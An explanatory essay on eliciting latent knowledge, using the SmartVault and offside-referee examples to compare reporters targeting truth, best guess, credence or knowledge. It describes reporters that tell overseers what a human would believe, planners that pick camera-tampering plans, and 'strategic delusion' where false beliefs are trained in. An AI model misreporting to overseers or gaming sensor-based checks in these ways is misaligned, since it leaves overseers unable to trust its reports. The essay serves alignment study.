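# Belief, credence or knowledge: what a reporter should elicit from a trained model

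## What a reporter is, and four things it could report

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it takes to be true about matters its overseers cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make powerful machine-learning systems safe. They had in mind models that learn to predict the world, and that can get good at it by picking up facts that nobody trained them to state and no human can check.

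The word "knowledge" in the name doesn't settle what a reporter should report. Most philosophers hold that a claim has to be true before anyone can know it, and a trained model can be wrong. Christiano and colleagues write that they "don't pretend to have a formal definition" of the term. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) recast the problem in mathematical form in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and ask for an AI that honestly reports its *beliefs*. Asking for knowledge and asking for beliefs are the same request when the model is certain and right, but not when it is unsure or mistaken.

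### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond and has many sensors and actuators (controllable moving parts). The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI operates them.

The core of this AI is a predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. People look at these forecasts and judge whether the result is good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. A planner then searches through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast footage looks good.

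An action sequence can produce footage that looks right without keeping the diamond safe. It might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The forecast footage can be identical to that of a sequence that does keep the diamond safe, so the planner has no basis for choosing the safe one. The owner could install more cameras, but the SmartVault may execute plans too complicated for any human to follow, and such a plan might defeat the extra cameras too.

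The predictor probably has information that the owner lacks, since it could hardly forecast what a tampered camera will show unless its computation took the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a model or part of a model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the predictor's internal state. In their sketch, the reporter is a second output "head" on the same network. It shares all the computation that works out what is going on, but it produces answers in words, while the original head produces video.

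The diamond's location is a latent variable, a fact about the world that the person asking cannot observe directly. Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Two parties can also differ in what they can infer from the same data. For example, a drone and its operator may both receive the drone's LiDAR feed (distance measurements made with a laser), but the drone can infer the shapes of the objects around it from the feed, while the operator cannot interpret it.

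Friedl and colleagues use "latent" in ELK to mean hidden from whoever asks the question. The fact may also be hidden from the model, which then has to infer it. The model's confidence in the fact can then range from a faint suspicion to near certainty.

### Two Bayes nets and two reporters

Nobody can say in general how a large neural network represents a diamond, so Christiano and colleagues start from a simplified case in which the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, without loops. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of the variables that point to it. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability that all the variables take a particular set of values, and fixing the observed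 variables gives new probabilities for the rest.

A net with two variables is enough to see this at work (the numbers are invented). One variable is whether the diamond is in the room, and an arrow runs from it to whether the camera shows a diamond. Suppose that, for some action sequence, the predictor's net gives the diamond a 0.5 chance of being in the room. If it is there, the camera shows it with probability 0.98. If it is gone, the camera shows a diamond anyway with probability 0.42, because this action sequence makes tampering easy. Now the footage shows a diamond. The two ways in which that could have come about have these probabilities:

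- diamond in the room, camera shows a diamond: 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49
- diamond gone, camera shows a diamond: 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21

The probability that the diamond is in the room, given the footage, is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.21) = 0.7.

A realistic predictor would have a far bigger net, and its variables might not be ones a human would pick. Some could be as low-level as the voltage on a wire. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor's has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. Answering a human question from the predictor's net requires converting its variables into the human's. In this example, that only takes searching the points for the diamond and checking which of the human's values covers its location.

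A reporter that works this way is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's own picture of the world into answers in human terms. A reporter could instead take only the footage and the actions from the predictor, then run the *human's* net on them to work out what a person would conclude. Christiano and colleagues call this the human simulator. They write that the direct translator fills in the human's variables with what the human "should believe", while the human simulator uses what the human "would believe" after seeing the same video and actions.

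In the small example, the owner's net differs from the predictor's in one entry. She knows nothing about this kind of tampering, so she gives only a 0.01 chance that the camera would still show the diamond if it were gone. Her probability that the diamond is in the room is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.005), or about 0.99. Given the same footage and predictor, the human simulator reports 0.99 and the direct translator reports 0.7.

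Christiano and colleagues also write both reporters out as short programs, for a toy universe that runs on the Game of Life. This is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes from step to step by fixed rules. The predictor models single cells. The humans in this universe see only total cell counts over large blocks, and they think in terms of objects that move about. Every question has the form "What is the probability that this object is at this place at this time?" Let *h* stand for a possible history of the cells, *P*(*h*) for the probability the predictor gives it after taking the observations into account, and Σ for a sum over all such histories. The two programs then compute:

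- direct translator: Σ *P*(*h*) × (1 if *h* contains the object's cell pattern at that place and time, otherwise 0)
- human simulator: Σ *P*(*h*) × (the probability a human would give to the object being there, after seeing what *h* looks like from outside)

The predictor's probabilities appear in both lines, but they are about the object itself in the direct translator and only about what a human would see in the human simulator.

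On questions where people can tell what happened, the two reporters give the same answers, so a training set of such questions does not separate them. This is why the pair has stayed in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under varying levels of oversight, still describes the problem in these terms. Finding the right translation for a real network is a separate and hard problem. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 work, names the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot precisely specify what the translating functions should do. For simple cases like the diamond, the intended translation is clear, and the rest of this section takes it as given.

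### Truth, best guess, credence, knowledge

Even a perfect direct translator delivers a probability for each answer, and someone still has to decide what the reporter should do with those probabilities. Friedl and colleagues point out that a question about a variable can mean several things to an agent that considers more than one value possible. It can be about whether there is a value the agent believes to be the right one, how much credence the agent gives to each value, or which value is its best guess. (It can also be about the expected value if the variable can be averaged, as a temperature can but "in the room" and "gone" cannot.) They settle on the best guess and note that the other readings would need their own definitions of honesty.

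Let *Y* be the variable of interest, here whether the diamond is in the room, and let *y* be one of its possible values. Then *P*(*Y* = *y* | *o*) is the probability the predictor gives to *y* after observing *o*.

If the target is the truth, the right output is the actual value of *Y*, regardless of *P*. Whether an answer is correct does not depend on anything in the model.

The best guess is the value *y* for which *P*(*Y* = *y* | *o*) is highest, also called the mode of the distribution. On a yes-or-no question, this is the answer with a probability above one half, but with more options the best guess can have a probability below one half. For example, if a predictor gives 0.4 to the diamond being in the vault, 0.35 to the robber's pack and 0.25 to "out of the country", its best guess is the vault, even though it gives 0.6 to the diamond being somewhere else.

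Credence is the probability *P*(*Y* = *y* | *o*) itself. A reporter with this target states the probability that the predictor assigns to a claim, or to each possible answer. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a weather reporter, which could either assert that the sun is shining or give probabilities of 0.6 for sunshine, 0.2 for rain and 0.2 for fog.

The traditional analysis of knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* lays it out, has three conditions. Someone knows a claim if the claim is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. A reporter with this target would state *Y* = *y* only when the predictor's belief meets all three, and would otherwise stay silent. Rebus Community's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a textbook chapter, counts any more than even confidence as belief, from a slight leaning to absolute certainty,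 so a probability of 0.7 is enough for belief. Christiano and colleagues use "know" more loosely, and rely on examples in which nobody would seriously doubt that the model knew better.

In the vault example, the predictor gives 0.7 to "the diamond is in the room", but the diamond is gone. At that probability, the diamond should be missing in three cases out of ten, and this is one of them. Suppose the probabilities in the predictor's net were accurate and it combined them correctly, so its belief has good grounds. The overseer asks, "Is the diamond in the room?"

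| Target | Output | Where the output comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | "No" | The state of the room |
| Best guess | "Yes" | The answer with the highest probability |
| Credence | 0.7 | The probability itself |
| Knowledge | No answer | The predictor has a belief with good grounds, but it is false |

The difference between "yes" and "no" matters most to an overseer, because she approves the plan on "yes" and rejects it on "no". Whether the difference between "yes" and 0.7 matters depends on how much risk she accepts. If she approves any plan that is more likely than not to keep the diamond safe, she approves on either output, but if she requires 95%, she approves only on "yes". If she rejects every plan without a clear "yes", "no" and silence lead to the same decision, but "no" means that the diamond is gone, while silence could also mean that the predictor leaned neither way, or that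 it was right without good grounds.

The choice of reporter would matter little if the diamond were in the room and the predictor assigned that a probability of 0.999 on good grounds. Three of the reporters would answer "yes" and the other would answer 0.999, and hardly any overseer would act differently on the two answers.

An answer is truthful if it is true, whatever the model believes, and honest if it states what the model believes, whether or not that is true. If we treat the best guess as the belief, as Friedl and colleagues do in their formal definition, "yes" is the honest answer in the vault and "no" is the truthful one. The answer 0.7 is honest in a different sense, because it correctly states the predictor's credence, and one empty room does not make it true or false.

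The human simulator would also answer "yes" here, because the owner's 0.99 and the predictor's 0.7 are both above one half. That answer, considered alone, passes the test for honesty. But Friedl and colleagues call an agent honest only if *every* answer it gives is honest, under any conditions it might meet. The human simulator fails that test if the predictor ever assigns a probability above one half to a theft that the owner would not suspect.

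## A hidden theft and the case for belief over truth

Suppose a thief plans to take the diamond and leave a fake on the pedestal. The planner is evaluating an action sequence that would let him do it, and the predictor predicts the swap. The predicted footage still appears to show the diamond, because the fake looks just like it on camera. The owner asks whether the diamond will still be in the room, and the reporter answers "yes".

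This is the clearest failure that ELK is meant to prevent. The predictor has the right answer, the reporter gives the wrong one, and the owner approves a plan that loses the diamond. A reporter meant to report the truth and one meant to report the predictor's beliefs would both have answered "no", so this case gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The reasons for preferring belief depend on why "yes" was a failure and on what would change if the predictor had also missed the swap.

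### When a wrong answer counts as a failure

Christiano and colleagues look for failures by playing a kind of game. A "builder" proposes a way to train a reporter, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the training would go wrong. To win, the breaker has to argue for three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words in it.
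- The answer is unambiguously wrong. This usually means that the question is about something concrete and that the situation is a central example. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond and runs off with it is a central example of robbery. Someone who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years is not.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong.

If the predictor had missed the swap, "yes" would still be false, but the third condition would not be met, so the breaker could not win with this case. A false answer that the model believes therefore does not count as a failure of ELK in this sense.

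The second condition excludes a different kind of case, where the answer is true by accident. Suppose the predictor expects the swap and the reporter says "yes" anyway, but the thief drops his fake on the stairs and flees empty-handed. The answer is true, so the breaker can't use it. It is still dishonest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, because the predictor's best guess was that the diamond would be gone. The three conditions pick out failures that nobody would dispute, but a reporter can avoid all of those and still be dishonest.

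### What an accurate forecast shows about knowledge

The third condition needs evidence, since nobody can look up what a neural network knows. Christiano and colleagues write that a model most likely knows its answer is wrong when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event occurred. In one of their examples, a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. A predictor that forecasts the rip must track the screen in some way. If the reporter then denies that anything has happened, its answer conflicts with the information the predictor used to forecast the rip.

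The swap is harder to judge, because a perfect fake gives the same footage as an untouched diamond. A predictor that overlooked the thief would also correctly forecast footage of a diamond on the pedestal. Comparing this forecast with one for a plan that lets the thief in without a fake gives better evidence. If the second forecast shows an empty pedestal, the first depended on the fake. A predictor that had overlooked the thief would forecast a diamond in both cases.

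An appendix by Christiano and colleagues lists several signs of knowledge along these lines. Some of them use the model's loss, the number that training reduces, which for a predictor measures how far its forecasts are from what happens. One sign is that a feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact in question and causes the model to get a lower loss. Another is that, on the given input, the model's outputs get a much lower loss in the real world than they would in a world where the reporter's answer was the better one. A perfect fake is a hard case for this second test, because the same footage would be right in both worlds. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that knowledge requires any of these signs, and they leave the final decision to human judgement.

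### One predictor state, two worlds

An owner would presumably prefer the truth to the predictor's opinion. Friedl and colleagues reply that truth may be too much to ask of an agent, because it may not know everything about its environment, while honesty is "always attainable".

A reporter is a function *r*(*q*, *s*) of a question *q* and the predictor's internal state *s*. Suppose that in two worlds the camera has recorded the same footage and the planner proposes the same actions, so the predictor ends up in the same state. In the first world, the diamond will stay on the pedestal. In the second, a thief is on his way by a route that has left no trace in anything the predictor receives. If the owner asks whether the diamond will stay, the reporter gives the same answer in both worlds, because *q* and *s* are the same. "Yes" is false in the second world, and "no" is false in the first. The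 reporter could avoid a falsehood by declining to answer, but then the owner has no answer. Better training can't help, because it only replaces *r* with another function of *q* and *s*, and the argument applies to all such functions.

Belief avoids this difficulty because the predictor's probabilities are part of its state, so its best guess is the same in both worlds and a single answer is honest in both. A function *r* that always gives the honest answer therefore exists, but the argument doesn't show how to find it. The argument also assumes that the predictor has beliefs about what the owner is asking about. Friedl and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment.

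The predictor's uncertainty limits how often a reporter can be right. Suppose again that the predictor gives 0.7 to the diamond being in the room, and that this probability is accurate, so the diamond is in the room in 70% of the worlds that would leave the predictor in this state. Always answering "yes" is then right 70% of the time, and no reporter that reads only this state and always answers can do better.

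The argument rules out a reporter that is never wrong, but an owner could still ask for one that is right as often as possible. That target is attainable, and it is not the same as belief. Suppose the predictor is badly calibrated and gives 0.6 to the diamond being safe in a set of states where it is actually safe only 40% of the time. The honest answer is "yes", but a reporter that answers "no" in these states will be right more often. It corrects the predictor instead of translating it. To learn the correction, though, the reporter needs training cases in which someone has found out where the diamond was, and ELK is about questions for which nobody can. (Friedl and colleagues prove that for a capable enough agent with enough information, the best guess is always true, so the two targets coincide.)

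### Why a report of belief might be enough

Even if we can elicit what the predictor believes, that may not be enough to protect the diamond. The argument that it is enough starts with the planner, which chooses action sequences by the footage the predictor forecasts. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera *because* a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must show up somewhere in the probabilities the predictor has inferred for its variables. A direct translator can then report it.

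Consider a planner choosing between two plans, with invented numbers. The first plan locks an inner door, and the predictor gives a 0.95 chance that the camera will show a diamond and the same chance that the diamond will be in the room. The second plan lets the thief in with his fake, which raises the chance of a diamond on camera to 0.99 but lowers the chance of a diamond in the room to 0.02. A planner that goes by footage alone picks the second plan, but the owner rejects it if she is also told what the predictor believes about the diamond.

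So a plan gains nothing from tampering that the predictor foresees. Tampering that it doesn't foresee cannot be why the forecast looks good, so on this argument the planner doesn't select for it. A clever thief may still get past the SmartVault, but that would be an ordinary failure, like that of a lock or an alarm.

The argument depends on how the predictor makes its forecasts. In a Bayes net, a forecast of footage after a swap depends on the variables that represent the swap. Christiano and colleagues accept that a real network might also exploit "simple heuristics or correlations". It could have learned from old footage that certain actuator movements are usually followed by a picture of a diamond, without representing the fake that explains why. A plan with these movements would score well, and even a perfect direct translator would not report the theft.

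### How a strong search selects the predictor's mistakes

A second weakness remains even if the predictor represents everything it predicts. Once the owner approves plans based on the reporter's output, the planner is searching for plans that the reporter will label safe. Some of these plans are safe, but others lose the diamond when the predictor wrongly predicts that they will keep it. A wider search finds more of these mispredicted plans.

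As an illustration, suppose the planner considers 1,000 plans and the predictor is wrong about the diamond in 1% of cases, equally often for plans that keep it and plans that lose it. The reporter translates perfectly, and the owner approves every plan for which it says that the diamond will be safe. The outcome depends on how many of the 1,000 plans would actually work:

| Plans that keep the diamond | Approved, and keep it | Approved, but lose it | Share of approved plans that lose it |
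|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| 20 | about 20 | about 10 | about 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The predictor is equally accurate in all three rows. Its mistakes hardly matter against a weak thief, when half the plans work, but they make up much of what the owner approves against a strong thief, when few or no plans work. The problem gets worse if the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted chance of success. If the predictor gives 0.97 to the sound plans but 0.99 to a plan that exploits a gap in its model of physics, the planner will choose the 0.99 plan.

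Accurate probabilities would help, because the danger comes from a predictor that is confidently wrong. In the middle row, a predictor that accounted for how few plans work would give each approved plan about a 0.67 chance of working, and an owner who insists on 95% would reject them all.

A reporter that always told the truth would have rejected the ten bad plans, so the owner is worse off here with one that reports only what the predictor believes. But the argument from the two worlds still applies. Unless something in the predictor's state distinguishes the ten bad plans from the sound ones, no reporter that reads this state can reject only the bad ones. The owner would do better to improve the predictor, let the planner search through fewer plans, or have someone check the chosen plan by other means. Honest reports remove the incentive for tampering that the predictor foresees, but they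 do not guarantee that the diamond is safe.

### Training labels and the operator who fools the AI

Whatever the designers' target, training labels usually record what happened, as far as the labeller can tell. Nobody has labels for what the predictor believes. In one strategy that Christiano and colleagues examine, a trusted person operates the SmartVault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then writes down the correct answers.

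They imagine a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. The observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A human simulator that copies the observer outputs "the diamond is safe", which the operator labels an error. If the predictor has detected vulnerability 9, the direct translator gives the right answer.

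Sometimes, though, the operator may find a trick that fools the AI as well. The predictor then takes the diamond to be safe, the direct translator faithfully reports this, and the label says that the diamond is gone. The training penalises the translator for doing what its designers want. Christiano and colleagues mention this possibility, but argue that the predictor must have identified the vulnerability if it correctly predicted that everything would look fine on video. They add that the argument has subtleties. One is that a predictor that noticed no hack and expected nothing to happen would forecast the same normal footage.

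These penalties do less harm than one might expect if the agent chooses its answers based on its own beliefs. Suppose a true answer earns a reward of 1 and a false one earns 0. The expected reward for answering *y* is then *P*(*Y* = *y* | *o*), the agent's own probability for *y*, which is highest for its best guess. At 0.7 for "in the room", answering "yes" has an expected reward of 0.7 and answering "no" has 0.3. Friedl and colleagues conclude that rewarding truth gives such an agent a reason to be honest, even when its honest answer turns out to be wrong.

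But a separately trained reporter might not share the predictor's beliefs. If the operator's successful tricks have something in common, such as an odd burst of actuator commands, training could produce a reporter that answers "gone" whenever it detects that burst. Its answers would be true more often than the direct translator's, but they would no longer show what the predictor believes.

Mistakes in the labels are a different problem. Friedl and colleagues distinguish random mistakes, which may leave the incentive for honesty intact, from mistakes with a pattern that the agent can learn. If there is such a pattern, the agent gets the most reward by reproducing it, and so learns to say what the labeller would say.

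Even perfect labels from the operator would not single out the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that still reasons with the human's Bayes net but much more thoroughly than any observer, in effect checking all hundred vulnerabilities. It misses an attack only when the predictor has missed it too, and the direct translator also gets those cases wrong, so no label in the training set favours one reporter over the other. Their answers differ later, when the SmartVault finds an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The predictor models this attack, so the direct translator reports it, while the other reporter still reports that all is well.

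### The case for truth as the standard

Some researchers would rather judge an AI system's statements by whether they are true than by whether the system believes them. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes rules for AI systems that make statements to the public. It calls a system "undeluded" if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful, but honesty alone is not enough, because an honest system will state its false beliefs too.

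They choose truth mainly because anyone can compare a statement with the world without first settling what it means for an AI to believe something. They also doubt that anyone could enforce honesty, because a developer who wanted a system to get away with lies could make it too opaque for others to tell what it believes. And when many AI systems work together, they can produce a falsehood even though no identifiable part says anything it disbelieves, just as a company's spokesperson can sincerely repeat what her colleagues know to be false.

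They also describe "strategic delusion". If training rewards a false statement and also requires honesty, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. A developer could even cause this on purpose and switch the false belief on when it was useful. This is a worry for ELK, where the reporter and the predictor may share most of a network. Training that rewards "the diamond is safe" and checks the answer against the predictor's beliefs could change those beliefs. Christiano and colleagues limit the danger by requiring the modified model to do its original task about as well as before, which counts against false beliefs that make its forecasts worse. But a false belief about a perfect fake need not make any forecast worse, since the footage looks the same whether or not the diamond is there.

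Evans and colleagues want a system to avoid only "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that current AI should have been able to recognise as such. Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on the information the system had, how well current AI understands the subject, and the standard expected in that field. A predictor that received no trace of the thief would not be negligent, so the argument from the two worlds doesn't count against this standard. Their rules also allow a system to stay silent, but silence is little help to an owner who has to approve or reject a plan.

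Using this standard in the vault requires someone to judge the answers. To call "the diamond is in the room" a negligent falsehood, the judge needs a way to estimate where the diamond is, and the owner has only the misleading footage. Evans and colleagues concede that people will find it harder to evaluate the truthfulness of more capable systems. They compare the extreme case to a hunter-gatherer assessing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. They suggest, among other things, having other AIs assist human judges and making systems more transparent, so that people could use something like a lie detector on them. But a lie detector checks for a mismatch between what a system says and what it believes, so people would still need a way to tell what the system believes.

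Christiano and colleagues see the two projects as compatible, and regard their counterexamples as simple obstacles that any truthful AI would have to overcome. Truth is the better standard for statements that a third party can check, because a system that reports its false beliefs still fails it. In the hidden theft, nobody can check the diamond before approving the plan, but the predictor's state is available to read.

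### How truth comes back in the translation

Truth still matters when belief is the target, because someone has to work out what the predictor's variables stand for. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor's model and the human's model both forecast well because each corresponds to reality in some way. Direct translation should then go from the predictor's model to reality, and from reality to the human's model. For example, if a variable in each model tracks the diamond, the reporter should translate the predictor's variable as the human's. They admit that they cannot say precisely why we should expect such translations to exist.

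This picture resembles the correspondence theory of truth, on which a claim is true if it matches how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it with the coherence and pragmatist theories as the early twentieth-century views most significant for today's debate. A coherence theory says, roughly, that a claim is true if it fits into a whole system of beliefs. Coherence would be a poor test for a reporter, because a human simulator can give answers that fit together perfectly even when the diamond is in the thief's pack.

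People discussing ELK online have also borrowed the "radical interpreter", a figure associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson. This interpreter has to work out what the sentences of a language mean without understanding any of them beforehand. In one version of the thought experiment, the interpreter has all the physical facts, so it could watch the predictor's internal state as the diamond came and went, and note which parts changed with it.

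The owner has no such access to the facts. She can only compare the predictor's state with her own beliefs about the diamond, and when she is wrong, she will mistake a correct state for an error. If she chooses the translation that agrees with her most often, she will end up with the human simulator.

Translation gets harder still when the human's own concept is defective. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that knows flu comes from viruses, while the people asking it questions believe in miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the hosts ask whether there was miasma in the house. The literally true answer is "no". Christiano and colleagues would want "yes", because something real spread the illness and plays the part that miasma plays in the hosts' thinking, but they would want "no" if someone had poisoned the guests instead. They treat the example as a borderline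 case outside the narrow problem they are trying to solve.

The diamond raises no such difficulty. There, a variable's correspondence with the world can settle what it means, even if the variable is sometimes wrong. A fuel gauge shows how much petrol is in the tank because its needle normally follows the level, and a needle stuck at "full" still indicates a full tank even when the tank isn't full. In the same way, a variable that has followed the diamond through thousands of ordinary days still stands for the diamond on the day a thief steals it without the predictor detecting the theft. The direct translator will then honestly report that the diamond is in the room.

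## A referee with a mistaken model, and honest answers that are false

A predictor that honestly reports a stolen diamond as safe may have received no evidence of the theft, or it may have misread the evidence it received. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee. They also prove that an agent with enough information and enough skill makes only correct best guesses, so its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. If the proof's assumptions held for the most capable models, it would hardly matter whether a reporter for those models aimed at the truth or at what they believe.

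### The true model and the agent's model

Friedl and colleagues describe situations with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets whose arrows represent causes. In these diagrams, chance variables describe the environment, decision variables represent what the agent does, and a utility variable represents what training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding. In place of a probability table, a decision has the agent's policy, which specifies what the agent does for each thing it might observe.

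The referee decides whether a player is offside (roughly, too close to the opposing goal when a teammate plays the ball). He relies on linesmen, assistants who watch from the side of the pitch. Let *Y* be whether the player is offside, *X* what the linesmen report, and *D* the referee's call. One arrow runs from *Y* to *X*, because the linesmen respond to what they see, and another from *X* to *D*. No arrow runs from *Y* to *D*, so *Y* is a latent variable for the referee.

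Friedl and colleagues keep two diagrams of every situation. The true model, M∗, records how the environment works, and the agent's model, Mᴬ, records how the agent believes it works. Write Pᴬ for the probabilities in the agent's model and *o* for what the agent has observed. Their two definitions are then:

- The answer *D* = *y* is truthful if and only if *Y* = *y*.
- The answer *D* = *y* is honest if and only if Pᴬ(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pᴬ(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*) for every possible value *ŷ*.

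If two values tie for the highest probability, both answers are honest.

### The trusting referee and the suspicious referee

In the first version of the example, the linesmen are 99% accurate and the referee knows it. Friedl and colleagues don't say how often players are offside, so suppose that it happens in 60% of the situations the linesmen have to judge. When they report "offside", there are two possibilities:

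- player offside, linesmen right: 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594
- player onside, linesmen wrong: 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004

After an "offside" report, the probability of offside is 0.594 / (0.594 + 0.004), or about 0.993, so the referee calls offside. About 7 in 1,000 of these honest calls are false. After an "onside" report, the probability of offside is about 0.015, so he calls onside. Over all his calls he is wrong 1% of the time. His model of the linesmen is perfect, and a cleverer referee with the same reports would do no better. He needs more information, such as a camera level with the defenders. For the same reason, no reporter can tell two worlds apart when the predictor is in the same state in both.

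In the second version, the linesmen never make a mistake, but the referee believes they take bribes and signal for whichever team they want to win. His model has no arrow from *Y* to *X*, so their report gives him no reason to change his mind about *Y*. When a player scores from an onside position, the linesmen correctly report "onside", but the referee's probability of offside stays at 0.6 and he disallows the goal. Like the referee in the first version, he is honest but wrong, even though he had all the information he needed to get it right.

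The two referees differ in their regret, which is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone with the same observations. If a correct call earns 1 and a wrong call earns 0, the figures are:

| | Trusting referee | Suspicious referee |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy of the linesmen | 99% | 100% |
| His policy | Follows the report | Always calls offside |
| Wrong calls | 1% | 40% |
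| Wrong calls under the best policy | 1% | 0% |
| Regret | 0 | 0.4 |

Missing information causes no regret, because the best policy lacks it too. A wrong model can cause regret, but doesn't always. A referee who thought that 99% accurate linesmen were only 90% accurate would still follow every report, so he would make the same calls as the trusting referee. His mistake would matter only in a match where, say, 95% of the doubtful positions were offside. After an "onside" report there, he would put the probability of offside at 0.68, when it is actually 0.16, and overrule the linesmen.

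The two kinds of error need different remedies. New sensors help a predictor that had no trace of the thief, but one that disregards its sensors needs different training. A SmartVault's owner can't tell from an honest "yes" which problem she has. Asking about the model itself might tell her, since the suspicious referee would say that the linesmen's signals have nothing to do with where the players stand. But in Friedl and colleagues' framework every question asks for the value of a variable, so nobody can ask about an arrow missing from the model. They list this as a limitation.

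### When honest answers are also true

The theorem has one condition on information and another on skill. The first requires the agent to be "in a position to correctly guess" *Y*. This means that, given anything the agent might observe, *Y* has a single most likely value under the true model, and this value is the actual one except in cases with a total probability of zero. The trusting referee fails this condition because his linesmen mislead him 1% of the time. Friedl and colleagues show that being in a position to guess is equivalent to being in a position to know, where the observations give one value a probability of 1. This is a much stronger condition than the word "guess" suggests, and hardly any real sensor would meet it.

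The skill condition requires the agent's regret to stay below some threshold, even when the environment changes. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. It learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". A capable agent stops repeating the reading and works out the wind from the other measurements.

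They rely on an earlier theorem to get from low regret to an accurate model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent's choices across many such changes reveal its model of the environment. The changes are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or reversing it.

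In an invented example, a referee must call offside or onside without a report from the linesmen, and he thinks the probability of offside is 0.6. Someone tells him that, with probability *p*, a prankster has moved the player onside, and that otherwise nothing has changed. His probability of offside becomes 0.6 × (1 − *p*), so his best call switches from "offside" to "onside" when *p* passes 1/6. An outsider who doesn't know the 0.6 can vary *p*, see where the referee switches, and calculate 0.5 / (1 − 1/6) = 0.6. If the referee sometimes gives up as much as 0.02 in expected reward, he may switch slightly too early or too late, and the outsider's estimate will fall between about 0.588 and 0.612. With a limit of 0.01, the range is about 0.594 to 0.606.

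Richens and Everitt show that this works for whole networks of variables, including ones the agent never observes. When regret is small, the error in each entry of the reconstructed probability tables is at most proportional to the regret. They tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

Friedl and colleagues' proof then goes as follows, with δ for the agent's regret:

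1. Each entry in the tables of the agent's model differs from the true entry by at most a constant times δ.
2. The probability of a full set of values is a product of such entries. Swapping the true entries for the agent's, one at a time, changes the product by a small amount at each swap, so the total error is still at most proportional to δ.
3. The probability of *Y* = *y* given *o* is the probability of both together divided by the probability of *o*. Each of these has an error at most proportional to δ, so their ratio does too, as long as the true probability of *o* is above zero.
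4. The observations settle the answer, so the true model gives the actual value a probability of 1. The agent therefore gives it at least 1 − *K*δ, for some constant *K*, and gives any other value at most *K*δ. Once *K*δ is below one half, the actual value is the agent's best guess.

An agent can pass this point while its probabilities are still far from correct. Suppose the suspicious referee starts to trust his perfect linesmen a little and estimates their accuracy at 70%. After an "onside" report, he gives offside a probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28), or about 0.39. The true probability is 0, but he now correctly calls onside. Any estimate above 60% would have led him to the same call.

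In other cases the threshold is very strict, because *K* can be large. It grows with the number of variables and the number of values they can take. It also grows as the observation gets rarer, because the third step divides by the observation's probability. For example, a pattern of sensor readings might have a probability of 0.002 and occur only when the diamond is gone. If the agent's model wrongly assigns half of that probability to cases where the diamond is safe, the agent is undecided when the pattern appears, though its tables may be off by as little as 0.001. A theft by a new method is likely to be this sort of rare event. The proof shows that a threshold exists for each environment, but gives no practical way to tell whether a particular model has reached it.

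### The assumptions behind the theorem

Besides the two conditions on information and skill, the proof depends on these assumptions:

- The agent's model and the true model contain the same variables.
- The agent is never wrong about what it has observed. The referee may doubt whether the linesman is right to raise his flag, but not whether the flag went up.
- The decision is "unmediated": it doesn't influence anything in the environment that affects the reward. A referee's call doesn't move the player.
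- The best policy depends on what the environment is like. If a referee earned the same whatever he called, his choices would reveal nothing about his model.

The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions depend on exact numerical coincidences. For example, a variable might change the spread of the reward but not its average. An agent that maximises its average reward would never respond to that variable, so its choices could not show its beliefs about it.

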